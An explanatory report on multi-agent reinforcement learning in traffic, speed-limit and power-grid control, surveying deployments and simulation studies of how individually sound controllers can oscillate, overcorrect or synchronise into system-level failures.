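# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in critical infrastructure and the risk of system-level failure

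## What is multi-agent reinforcement learning, and where does it control infrastructure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and comes to favour actions that have scored well. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several controllers learn this way in a shared environment, where each one's actions affect the others. Researchers have applied both methods to power grids, road networks and other critical infrastructure, where conditions change constantly and no single control room can easily follow every part. The safety concern is that controllers can each do well by their own measure and still produce a bad result for the whole system, such as a blackout or a gridlocked district. This is a system-level failure because testing any one controller alone would not reveal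 it.

### One controller

In *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, Song, Eder and colleagues (2026) simulated deliberately simple junctions with traffic lights. Each junction has an agent, a controller that observes part of a system and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The agent observes the density of traffic on each incoming lane. Every 17 seconds it chooses between two actions, keeping the current green or switching to the other road after two seconds of amber. Its reward is the negative of the queue length, so ten waiting cars score −10 and an empty junction scores 0. The agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is here a neural network.

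Training consisted of 500 simulated runs of 10,000 seconds each. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The reward depends only on queue length, so it gives the agent no incentive to account for pedestrians, ambulances or the next junction down the road.

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, writes as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, r, γ, ρ⟩. S is the set of possible states and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken; r is the reward; γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less; and ρ is the probability distribution of the starting state. The agent looks for the policy π with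 the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

"Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which is a strong assumption for a traffic light with only four lane sensors.

### Several controllers

One agent could in principle control all of a city's traffic signals, but the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of junctions. With two choices per junction, three junctions have 8 possible joint actions and thirty have more than a billion. A central controller also needs every sensor reading on time. Giving each junction its own agent avoids both problems but creates others.

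*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard model for agents that share a reward, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The model is a tuple, ⟨M, S, A, T, R, Ω, O, t_H, γ, ρ₀⟩. M is the set of agents, and A now contains joint actions, with one component per agent. T gives the transition probabilities, as P does in Jin's notation. R is the single reward that all the agents share. Ω is the set of observations they might receive, O gives the probability of each, and t_H is the number of time steps.

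Ω and O matter because no agent sees the full state, so each agent's policy has to rely on its own history of observations and actions. For example, if a long queue at a junction has not cleared after three successive green lights, the agent there can infer that the road ahead may be blocked, which it could not infer from the queue's length alone. A single agent that knows how the system behaves can summarise its history as a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, without losing any information it needs to choose its actions. When there are several agents, they have different histories and therefore different beliefs. Each agent's best action then depends on what the others are about to do, which they decide using information it does not have.

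The shared reward is a modelling choice, and working systems often don't use one. In the decentralised versions that Song and colleagues tested, each junction's reward counts only its own queues. The model is then a stochastic game, in which each agent has its own reward function and maximises its own total. Separate rewards can produce a bad joint result even when training has worked as intended, whereas under a shared reward such a result means that learning has gone wrong somewhere.

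### How the agents learn

In independent learning, each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of its environment. For example, an agent at a road junction sees only its own lanes and queues, and observes its neighbours' actions only through the bunches of traffic they send. The agents don't need to communicate, but each agent's environment keeps changing as its neighbours learn. Each agent's reward also depends on its neighbours' actions as well as its own, and separating their contributions is known as the credit assignment problem.

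Centralised training with decentralised execution uses information that is available in a simulator but would not be available to each junction in the street. A common design uses two neural networks. The "actor" is the policy, and it receives only the data that its junction's sensors will supply in the street. The "critic" receives data from every junction and estimates how well the whole road network is doing, and this estimate guides the actor's updates. After training, engineers remove the critic and each junction runs on its actor alone. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) works this way. Often all the agents also share one set of neural network weights, which reduces the computation needed for training.

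Fully decentralised learning also removes the central trainer. In *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, Ding and Pournaras (2026) give the example of traffic signals. Each junction learns from its own data and occasionally exchanges learned parameters with its neighbours, for instance by averaging its network weights with theirs, without sharing raw traffic data. Bhustali and colleagues also count independent learners that exchange nothing as decentralised training. Ding and Pournaras object to central training because infrastructure often has several owners who cannot or will not pool their operating data. They also argue that decentralised learning makes infrastructure more resilient, but only if credit assignment and communication can be made to work.

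In a simulated corridor of three junctions, Song and colleagues found that one central controller gave the shortest travel times and that independent learners acting on local information did only slightly worse. A single policy copied to all three junctions fell behind as main-road traffic grew, because the middle junction, which receives main-road traffic only from its neighbours, needs different behaviour from the two at the ends. All three arrangements kept queues stable over a wider range of demand than MaxPressure, a fixed rule that assigns green lights according to imbalances in queue length.

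The researchers then put the copied policy at each of 13 junctions in a row. With junctions 700 metres apart, about 57% of vehicles drove through all 13 without stopping. About 93% get through a single junction without stopping, so if the junctions were independent, the figure for all 13 would be roughly 0.93¹³, or 39%. The agents exchanged no messages, but the platoons of cars passing from one junction to the next brought the lights into step. This coupling through the environment helped under favourable conditions, on single-lane roads with no turning traffic, and it may not always help.

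Bhustali and colleagues measured the loss on a different task, the inspection and repair of four deteriorating components, which was small enough for them to compute a near-perfect central plan for comparison. Decentralised agents came within 0.3% of that plan on average when the system failed as soon as any one component did, but the average loss was 10.3% when any one working component could keep the system going. The agents still beat well-tuned rules of thumb in both cases. They had the most trouble coordinating in systems with the most spare components, which engineers add for safety.

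### What a power grid requires

A power grid stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Frequency indicates whether they match. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops below its nominal value, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Voltage must also stay within limits, but it varies from place to place, while frequency is nearly uniform across a connected grid. Jin gives typical bounds of 59.8 to 60.2 hertz for frequency and 95% to 105% of the nominal value for voltage.

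Every power line has a capacity, which depends largely on heat. *AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that hot, still weather lowers a line's capacity and cool or windy weather raises it, but that operators have traditionally used fixed, cautious ratings. When a line goes out of service, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines in proportions determined by physics.

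Grid operators therefore plan so that the loss of any one major component, such as a generator, line or transformer, leaves enough capacity to carry on. This is the N-1 criterion, where N is the number of components, and the unused capacity it requires is the grid's margin. A fault can do damage before a person has time to react, so the protection must already be in place, and control-room software repeatedly checks it against lists of possible failures. For critical areas such as city centres, planners sometimes prepare for two or three simultaneous losses, but they do not generally plan for rarer events such as the loss of an entire substation. The N-1 criterion offers no assurance when many small devices disconnect together and their combined capacity exceeds that of the largest single component.

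### Where learning agents are in use

It helps to sort the evidence by the stage a system has reached (simulation, a trial in which people approve its actions, or automatic operation) and by whether one agent or several control it.

| Sector | Furthest stage with evidence | Agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed limits | Automatic operation in Tennessee since March 2024 | 67, with one shared policy |
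| Traffic signals | Automatic control of three junctions in Salford from 2020; human-approved plans for ten junctions in a Chinese city | Several junctions at once; number of separate agents unclear |
| Power grids | Simulation for learning controllers; advisory tools in practice | One or several, in simulation |
| Data-centre cooling | Automatic operation under supervision at Google, announced in 2018 | One system per site, as far as is known |
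| Water, rail, telecoms | No field deployment established | None established |

Reinforcement learning for power grids has been researched extensively but used little in practice. Jin lists seven tasks that might suit it, from controlling frequency in real time to rearranging local networks over hours or days, and names safety during learning as a main obstacle. According to CSIS, AI tools for electricity in the United States are still at the pilot stage. CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 23% of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations such as forecasting demand, compared with 70% for managing and planning assets. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises. None of this evidence shows a group of learning agents acting on a live grid. Such agents may be most likely to reach the grid through customers'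 devices. CSIS describes "virtual power plants" that pool home batteries, car chargers and thermostats, with individual agents tuned to each customer's preferences.

This report has no field cases to assess for water, rail or telecoms, though some may exist. Ding and Pournaras include water networks among the systems that decentralised learning might suit, but they set out a research agenda and do not describe actual use. Google's cooling system shows that automatic operation can come early where one company owns the building and the sensors and bears the risk.

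Multi-agent reinforcement learning has gone further in traffic signal control, though most results still come from simulators. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) calibrated a simulated corridor with traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida. Their decentralised agents cut average delay by 4.9% to 19.9%, depending on the time of day, compared with lights that respond to vehicle detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports cuts of 11% to 32% at a single simulated junction. It also describes obstacles to use on real streets: many studies simplify the signal phases, and too few test what happens when demand changes.

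Some live systems do exist. The company VivaCity took control of three neighbouring junctions in Salford, Greater Manchester, in September 2020, according to Intelligent Transport's *Transport for Greater Manchester roll out AI controlled traffic junctions* (2020). In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the company says the system uses reinforcement learning and that journeys on key routes were 30% shorter while it was in control. This early figure comes from the vendor and covers a short period. A more recent pilot covers one busy junction in California. The US Department of Transportation's summary, *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), reports that the pilot reduced time spent in traffic by about 30%. It is unclear whether that controller uses reinforcement learning, and a pilot at one junction cannot show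 how agents interact.

The clearest example of human approval involves a language model rather than the small networks described so far. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters, partly by reinforcement learning, and used it at ten connected junctions in a large Chinese city. A forecasting program predicts the next day's traffic, the model drafts a signal plan, and experts at the traffic authority review the plan before it takes effect. Live changes are made only for incidents, under supervision. Over six weeks the researchers alternated weekly between the model and manual control, and average evening-peak queues were 9.3% shorter with the model (31.3 against 34.5). Staff time fell from more than two hours a day to about half an hour. The comparison is with human operators, so it does not show how the model would perform against a good conventional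 algorithm on real roads. One server runs the model for all ten junctions, and because plans are drawn up a day ahead, the junctions have little opportunity to react to one another.

Tennessee had been running a fully automatic system for over a year when Zou and colleagues wrote that such control of public infrastructure was infeasible on regulatory and safety grounds, though their view may hold for the city they worked in. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 agents that set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, each responsible for one overhead gantry. Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour. The agents decide in sequence, starting from the far end, so each can use the limit just chosen for the next gantry down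 the road as well as data from two nearby traffic sensors. Each agent has its own reward, which combines matching the traffic, slowing drivers smoothly before a jam, and keeping limits high when the road is clear.

The team trained eight agents with MAPPO on a simulated seven-mile stretch of road, then copied the resulting policy to all 67 gantries. Fixed rules correct any output that breaks an operating requirement, and the traffic centre's software checks the limits and posts them. Staff monitor the road but do not approve each change. US DOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) says the wider system gives the centre "recommended actions", including speed limits, which sounds more like advice than automatic control. Zhang and colleagues' account is more reliable on this point because they built the software and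 describe each step from sensor to gantry. The system had made 70 million decisions after a year, according to CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, a notice on a research community's website.

The policy reportedly acts without correction up to 98% of the time, but that figure excludes gantries whose maximum is below 70. With those included, the share is 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Most of the difference is harmless, because it comes from the policy selecting 70 on an empty road and a rule lowering that to the local maximum. The eastbound rush hour is more telling, since the share there is 86.5% even without those gantries.

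In the year after launch, crashes fell by 14% at times when the system showed reduced speed limits, compared with times in the previous year when it would have shown them. Crashes at other times rose by 12%. The 26% reduction in the paper's abstract appears to be the gap between these two changes. The crash record cannot separate the learned policy's effect from that of the earlier rule-based system, because both were used during the year after launch. A direct comparison on 15 mornings is better evidence for the learned policy. It correctly warned of slow traffic in 88.6% of cases, against 74.4% for the older rules running in parallel on the same sensor data. False warnings were about equally rare for both.

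Zhang and colleagues describe no learning on the road. The agents learned together in a simulator, and engineers revise the software between releases, after about a month of testing. The Tennessee deployment is therefore evidence about agents that trained together and now act together, but not about agents that keep adapting to one another in service. Its agents also have limited influence on the physical system. The designers assumed in training that only 5% of drivers would comply with the posted speed limits, and a wrong limit does not disconnect anything. A mistake by an agent that can switch off a generator or a large block of demand can directly cut supply or disconnect customers.

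## Why can controllers that each work well alone fail together?

Some causes come from how the agents learn and what their rewards measure. Another cause, overcorrection, applies equally to controllers that follow fixed rules.

### Learning while the neighbours learn

Proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm will find a good policy usually assume that the environment follows fixed rules. In Q-learning, a simple algorithm of this kind, the agent estimates the long-run reward from each action in each state and adjusts the estimate after every try. As Hammond, Chan and colleagues explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), this procedure leads a single agent to the best policy under modest conditions. But several agents with different goals can follow the same procedure and cycle without ever settling.

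Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, write down what one agent, i, faces when the others are learning too:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ∏ πⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ)

The left side, Pᵢ, is the probability of the next state s′ as agent i experiences it, given the present state s and its own action aᵢ. On the right, P describes the physical system, which responds to every agent's actions, and a₋ᵢ is the actions of all the other agents. πⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ after observing oⱼ. The sum runs over every combination of the others' actions, and the product runs over every other agent. Pᵢ keeps changing during training because the policies πⱼ change, even though P stays the same.

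Suppose two homes on the same cable each have a battery controlled by a learning agent, and the voltage drops too low only if both batteries charge at once. At first, the neighbour's battery charges at 2 a.m. on one night in ten. If the first home's agent tries charging at 2 a.m., the voltage drops too low on only 10% of nights, so the agent learns that this is a good time to charge. Meanwhile, the neighbour's agent learns the same thing and starts charging at 2 a.m. on nine nights in ten. When the first agent charges at 2 a.m. now, the voltage drops too low on 90% of nights, although the cable has not changed. If both agents then stop charging at 2 a.m., that hour becomes safe again and the cycle can restart.

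Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. The independent learners in Song and colleagues' three-junction corridor did almost as well as a central controller. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work in which chaotic learning becomes the norm as the number of agents grows, but they add that research on such dynamics has mostly used small, abstract games and simple algorithms. Engineers can also stop the learning before deployment, as they did in Tennessee, so that each agent's neighbours behave consistently from then on. Ding and Pournaras want infrastructure agents to keep learning through disruptions, which would bring the problem back after deployment.

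### Crediting the wrong action

Credit assignment would be a problem even if the neighbours' policies did not change. Ding and Pournaras use the example of a junction on a congested road where the queue fails to shrink. The junction's own signal timing may be poor, the junction upstream may be releasing too many cars, or the road ahead may be full. The agent's reward is the same in all three cases. If the agent lengthens a green light just as a large group of cars arrives from upstream, the queue grows and the agent learns to avoid long greens, even though the longer green may have been the right response.

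A shared reward has the same weakness. Suppose a local grid is 50 kilowatts short of power. Battery A discharges at 40 kilowatts, which cuts the shortage to 10, but battery B charges at 10 kilowatts, which raises it to 20. If both agents receive the overall improvement of 30 as their reward, B's agent learns that charging during a shortage is rewarded.

One solution is to compare the actual result with what would have happened if one agent had done nothing. Without A's action the shortage would have been 60 kilowatts, so A's contribution is 40. Without B's it would have been 10, so B's contribution is −10. A central trainer can make this comparison because it has data on every agent's action, but an agent with only local data has to estimate its contribution.

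### Harm that the reward leaves out

Perfect credit assignment would not help if the reward measured the wrong thing. In another of Ding and Pournaras's examples, a junction clears its own queue as fast as it can and floods the next junction with traffic. Its agent has correctly learned how its actions affect its own reward, but the congestion registers on the next junction's sensors. A purely local reward also penalises a junction for holding back its own traffic after an accident, which it may need to do so that the corridor as a whole can recover.

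Even an agent whose goal covers the whole system cannot see some harm, because it appears only when many small effects add up. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) models this with a threshold T. Each agent raises its own variable xᵢ and cannot see the others'. Their shared goal has the value a + Σxᵢ while the total Σxᵢ is at most T, and a − Σxᵢ once the total exceeds T. Every increase therefore benefits everyone until the total passes T, at which point the value falls by about 2T.

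In an electrical version, a street transformer might have 100 kilowatts to spare and supply car chargers that draw 7 kilowatts each. Fourteen chargers use 98 kilowatts, and a fifteenth overloads the transformer. Each charger would easily pass a test on its own, because it uses only 7% of the spare capacity. Manheim's agents fail because they lack information about the total, even though they share the same goal.

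### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents have the same goals and by whether their designers want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. It can arise when two good strategies are incompatible, such as driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent in a two-player game with one winner and one loser can largely ignore this problem, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees it a minimum result against any opponent, but agents that need to cooperate have no such guarantee.

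Hammond and colleagues tested this with language models rather than MARL agents. They trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. When paired on a simulated road, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 for a pair without the special training. Each rule works when everyone follows it, so testing either model only with others trained on the same rules would not have revealed the problem.

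Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly as any outcome in which at least one agent could do better without another doing worse. Their infrastructure examples are roads and communication networks, where companies' agents could each take as much capacity as suits their owners until little is left for anyone else. Every agent may be doing exactly what its owner asked, so making agents more faithful to their owners does not remove the problem.

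Collusion is cooperation between parties that the public needs to compete. For example, as adaptive pricing software spread among German petrol stations from 2017, margins rose in places where two stations competed.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of failure can worsen another. A channel for exchanging plans would help traffic lights with a common goal, but it could help rival electricity sellers keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another, whereas greater ability may worsen conflict and collusion. That forecast fits language models better than the small neural networks used in this field, which often have no way to communicate and only seconds to act.

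### Overcorrection: a worked example

The following illustration is simple arithmetic and does not model any real network. Suppose that n identical controllers all measure the same voltage error, e, and act at the same moment. Each one makes a change that would remove a fraction g of the error if it were acting alone. Together they remove n times as much, so the next error is

e(next) = e − n g e = (1 − n g) e

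With g = 0.8, a single controller performs well, leaving 0.2 of the error. Two controllers leave 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the minus sign means that they have overshot. Three leave 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the new error is bigger than the original. The table starts from a voltage that is 10 volts too low, and negative numbers mean that the voltage is too high.

| Controllers | Factor per step | Error at successive steps (volts) | Result |
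|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10, 2, 0.4, 0.08 | Fades smoothly |
| 2 | −0.6 | 10, −6, 3.6, −2.2 | Swings, but fades |
| 3 | −1.4 | 10, −14, 19.6, −27.4 | Swings and grows |

After t steps the error is (1 − n g)ᵗ times its original size. It dies away only if the factor lies strictly between −1 and 1:

−1 < 1 − n g < 1

Subtracting 1 from each part gives −2 < −n g < 0, and reversing the signs gives the stability condition:

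0 < n g < 2

When n g is below 1, the error shrinks without changing sign. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots zero by less each time, and at exactly 2 it oscillates forever at the same size. For g = 0.8, n g reaches 2 at n = 2.5, so adding a third controller makes the system unstable.

A controller with g = 0.8 comfortably satisfies the condition when tested alone, but that test cannot reveal the problem because the condition also depends on n, the number of controllers. An engineer who knows that there will be three controllers can restore the factor of 0.2 by cutting each one's g to a third, but the setting will be wrong again when someone installs more.

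The overshoot depends on timing as well as the number of controllers, because it happens when they react to the same measurement at the same time. If the three controllers took turns, as the Tennessee speed-limit agents do, and each measured the voltage after the previous one had acted, they would leave 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of the error, or less than 1%.

Real networks are more complicated, because batteries at different points on a cable affect its voltage by different amounts, and their power ratings limit how far the swings can grow. But the basic mechanism requires no learning and very little intelligence. Manheim cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each of which set its price by applying a fixed formula to the other's. Together they raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

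### Batteries that trained apart

Agents can learn to make the overlarge corrections in this example without anyone choosing them. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (Liu, Giraldo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network with 18 connection points, or buses, based on a standard test case for low-voltage grids. Three of the buses had batteries, each controlled by its own agent. Every 15 minutes, an agent could charge or discharge its battery at up to 60 kilowatts. The voltage limits were the usual 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, where 1 is the nominal value.

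The agents trained separately, each on data from its own smart meter, to protect customers' privacy. The software used two successive readings of voltage and current to build a simplified model, which treated the rest of the network as one voltage source behind one impedance (a quantity similar to resistance). The agent practised on this model, with corrections that reduced the typical error in estimated voltage to about 2%. Its reward fell when it used battery power and fell sharply when the voltage approached or crossed a limit. Training took about a third as long as with a full model of the network.

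Liu and colleagues first deployed the agents one at a time. Each reduced voltage swings and violations at its own connection point, although one battery sometimes lacked the power to raise the voltage to the lower limit of 0.95 per unit, 5% below nominal. They then deployed all three together. Between steps 40 and 60 of the simulation, the agents charged at the same time, and their combined demand pulled the voltage below the limit. The researchers do not report how far below it the voltage fell, so the severity of the violations is hard to judge.

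Their explanation matches the arithmetic above. Each agent trained on a model in which no other agents responded to the same conditions, so it learned to act as strongly as a battery must when it corrects the voltage alone. Errors in the voltage estimates cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents relied on similar estimates when they performed well alone. Continuing adaptation cannot explain the failure either, because the agents had finished training. The failure is closest to what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, because the agents together pushed voltages outside the limits even though every agent's reward penalised this.

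Liu and colleagues then added two forms of coordination. The first multiplies every agent's action by a scaling factor, β, between 0 and 1, which has the same effect as reducing g. The second is an optimisation step in which agents share their intended actions and estimated voltages. Each agent then makes the smallest changes to the intended actions that should keep all the voltages within limits.

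With three agents and β at 1, so that the optimisation had to do all the work, it greatly reduced the violations. The researchers then added three more agents, next to the original ones, and with β still at 1 the optimisation failed. Varying β gave the following results:

| Agents | Values of β that kept voltages within limits | What went wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Above about 0.5 | Too little room to correct the voltage |
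| 6 | Below about 0.4 | Too much combined charging or discharging |

The two ranges do not overlap. A network operator who had found a safe setting for three batteries would have an unsafe one after three more customers joined, even though none of the original equipment had changed. (One sentence in the paper concludes that a large β suits larger groups. That contradicts its own results, and also the reason it gives, which is that more agents produce more combined power.)

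The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of agents, because in the group of three every agent shared information with the other two, while in the group of six each agent shared only with its neighbours. The product of n and β does not predict the outcome either. Three agents at full strength stayed within limits with the help of the optimisation, but six agents at half strength, with the same total power, did not. The batteries are also very large for a residential network. Each stores 3 megawatt-hours, a couple of hundred times as much as a typical home battery, so one agent's decision moves the voltage much more than one household's could.

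The optimisation also requires a model of how the voltages respond to several batteries at once, and Liu and colleagues suggest fitting this model to data from a period when the agents run without coordination. On a real network, this would mean allowing the behaviour the method is meant to prevent, unless a good enough simulator could supply the data.

### Traders that trained together

Salazar-Peña and colleagues simulated eight agents learning at the same time in a shared environment. The agents represent customers, such as a hospital, a shopping centre, a university campus and a solar farm, connected to a modified version of a standard 34-node test network. Each agent has a battery and makes an hourly offer to buy or sell electricity, specifying a quantity and a price. Agents can trade with one another or, on worse terms, with the grid operator.

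The researchers compared three algorithms under three training arrangements. In the first, a central controller observes everything during training and afterwards. The second is centralised training with decentralised execution, using a central critic. In the third, each agent has only its own critic from the start. The algorithms were PPO, which the traffic studies also used; APPO, a version of PPO that collects experience from many simulations in parallel; and soft actor-critic (SAC), which is designed to keep its actions somewhat random. The table gives the average reward per simulated day.

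| Algorithm | Central control | Central critic in training only | Fully decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,099 | 3,005 | 2,743 |
| APPO | 3,144 | 3,097 | 2,998 |
| SAC | 3,140 | 3,158 | 55 |

SAC had the best result in the middle column but fell to almost zero in the last, where its worst result was −670. Based on the averages in the table, APPO lost 4.6% of the reward it earned under central control, though the paper reports this gap as 1% in some places and 8.3% in others.

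SAC may have collapsed because its objective rewards randomness. The algorithm maximises the expected value of r + αH, where r is the reward, H is the entropy (how random the agent's actions are) and α is the weight given to entropy. Randomness helps an agent discover strategies that it would otherwise miss, but in a group, each agent's random bids also disturb the other agents' rewards. A central critic can allow for this because it receives all the bids. With only one agent's observations and actions as input, a local critic can't distinguish the deliberate randomness of the seven other agents from an unpredictable market. Salazar-Peña and colleagues think that this created a feedback loop in which no agent had anything stable to learn.

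PPO limits the size of each policy update, which gives the other agents time to adjust. The researchers attribute APPO's success partly to a correction called V-trace, which gives less weight to experience collected under an outdated policy. But V-trace compares an agent's old policy with its new one, so it does not directly correct for changes in the neighbours' behaviour. The variety of experience from parallel simulations may have mattered more. The speed of learning alone does not explain the pattern. SAC finished with a learning rate 27 times APPO's, but PPO finished with an even higher one and did not collapse.

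All nine combinations used the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a simulation, so the results can't show how often SAC would fail or APPO would succeed. SAC's failure was probably not due to one bad choice of settings, because the researchers tried ten variants of each combination and kept adjusting the settings during training. The study also ran up to 34 agents, but it reports only training times for those runs, not how well the agents coordinated.

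### Why the results differ

The batteries in Liu and colleagues' study did not interact until they were already in operation, whereas the traders had 10,000 simulated days to learn what happens when others react to the same conditions. An agent trained in a group can learn that a smaller correction works better because the others will supply the rest. But the others are also changing as it learns, and SAC's collapse shows that this kind of learning can fail.

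The traders also had more information. They did not tell each other their plans, but the system broadcast market-wide indicators, such as the gap between supply and demand and the level of congestion on the lines. These showed them something like the total that is hidden from the agents in Manheim's model. Someone has to collect and publish those figures, and Salazar-Peña and colleagues leave the effects of delayed, lost or falsified signals to future work.

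Their reward function filled in much of the rest:

Rᵢ = R(base) × (1 + f(coop) × f(contrib)) − penalties

R(base) reflects the agent's own trading results and whether its actions reduced the grid's imbalance. The factor f(coop) rises when the whole system is doing well, and f(contrib) measures the agent's own contribution, including its effect on the imbalance. The penalties apply to trading with the grid operator and to unmet demand. The design directly addresses both credit assignment and harm elsewhere. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' batteries had a reward based on their own voltage and power use. Every version of the trading experiment included the broadcast indicators and the cooperation bonus, so the experiment cannot show how much effect either one had, or whether the APPO agents would have coordinated without them.

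The fully decentralised APPO market also had some poor results that its high reward did not reflect. Its average price was more than twice that under central control, and its agents met about 40% of their needs from one another instead of 60%. They imported power persistently, with an average shortfall of 58 kilowatt-hours per hourly step, compared with 4.5 under central control. The shortfall was steady, though, which makes it easier for a grid operator to plan for.

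SAC agents trained with a central critic earned the highest average reward in the whole experiment, but their market was the least steady of the three that the researchers examined in detail. Several agents would discharge their batteries at once to cover the same apparent shortage, leaving the grid with a surplus that reached 222 kilowatt-hours in the worst hour. The critic had access to every agent's actions during training, but in operation each agent had to act without information about what the others were about to do.

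## How could many controllers shut down or switch at the same moment?

Controllers can shut down or switch at the same moment without exchanging messages. They may all respond to the same signal, such as an electricity price or the grid's frequency. Or each may have learned that disconnecting is safer than staying connected when the others might disconnect. The evidence for shared signals is stronger, although much of it comes from controllers that follow fixed rules.

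### Batteries that follow one price

A grid benefits when households use electricity at different times. One family switches an oven on as another switches one off. Across N households, these random variations largely cancel out, and their size relative to total demand shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) simulates homes that each have a battery that charges when electricity is cheap.

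Each simulated home uses 0.5 kilowatts on average. Once an hour, its controller compares the current price with the highest price it will accept:

acceptable price = k + (q − k) S

S is the battery's charge, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). In one example k is 40 and q is 20, so the controller accepts a price of up to 40 when the battery is empty but only up to 20 when it is nearly full. If the current price is below this limit, the home takes its power from the grid and also charges the battery at the maximum rate. Otherwise it runs on the battery for as long as the charge lasts. The prices are random, with the same mean and spread as German short-term prices from 2014 to 2020.

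The rule cut average household electricity costs by more than three quarters with a 40 kilowatt-hour battery and the best values of k and q. But because every home follows the same price, variations in their demand no longer cancel out. A home with a 10 kilowatt-hour battery that charges at 2 kilowatts draws about 2.5 kilowatts while charging, five times its average, and all the homes often charged at once. Without batteries, total demand stayed close to its average and never reached twice that level, but with them it was often near zero or near its maximum.

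After a long expensive spell, all the batteries are empty and all the controllers will charge even at a high price, so a modest fall in price starts them all charging and causes a peak in demand. Han and colleagues note that generation may still be scarce then. The simulated homes have identical batteries and settings, which probably exaggerates the effect. The model also has no power lines or transformers, so it shows the peaks but not the blackouts that Han and colleagues suggest could follow.

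### Air conditioners in a local market

*Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2017) simulates 1,000 thermostat-controlled loads, such as air conditioners, that buy electricity in a local market every five minutes. Each unit bids between $10 and $50 per megawatt-hour, with higher bids as its room gets warmer. It can run only if its bid is at least as high as the market price. That price normally equals a base price set outside the local market, but it rises when the units would otherwise overload the local supply line, which has a limit of 70% of their combined maximum power.

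The base price was $42 for six hours, $20 for the next six, and then $9. At $42, most units bid too little to run, and within a few hours their rooms, which had started at different temperatures, had warmed to similar ones. At $20, demand rose to the line's limit and stayed there. At $9, demand swung widely and repeatedly hit the limit. Groups of units with similar bids ran at the same time. As their rooms cooled, their bids fell and they stopped, while other rooms warmed up and their units started.

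Giving the units different target temperatures made little difference, because each bid depends on how far a room is from its own target, and those distances had still converged. The market protected the line from overload but could not keep demand steady, and generators elsewhere on the grid would have to match the swings.

### Appliances that watch the voltage

A shared signal can also be physical. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (Nardelli and Kühnlenz, 2017) simulates appliances that are meant to stabilise the voltage by postponing their next cycle whenever it falls below 98% of normal. The model is a simple direct-current circuit, in which voltage plays the role that frequency plays in a real grid. When the supply dips, however, all the appliances postpone at once and the voltage jumps. They then respond to the jump together, which causes a deeper drop than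 the first, and the oscillation continues even after the original fault has gone. This is the same overcorrection as in the earlier worked example, but with devices that can only switch on or off.

In a second version, smart washing machines wait for a low price. During an expensive period, the prices they will accept gradually converge, so many of them start together when the price next falls. This makes the voltage drop, but the drop was much smaller when each machine also checked its local voltage before starting. The price reflects supply and demand across a whole market, whereas the voltage shows whether the local circuit can take another load. The comparison comes from single runs of a very simple model, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its size on a real grid.

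All three models use fixed rules, so they are evidence about automation in general and not about learning. The effect has also appeared outside simulation. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018) describes a field test in which researchers limited the heat pumps in 74 buildings for an hour and then released them all at noon. Demand rebounded to 64.8 kilowatts, about twice the peak in a second test with a staggered release.

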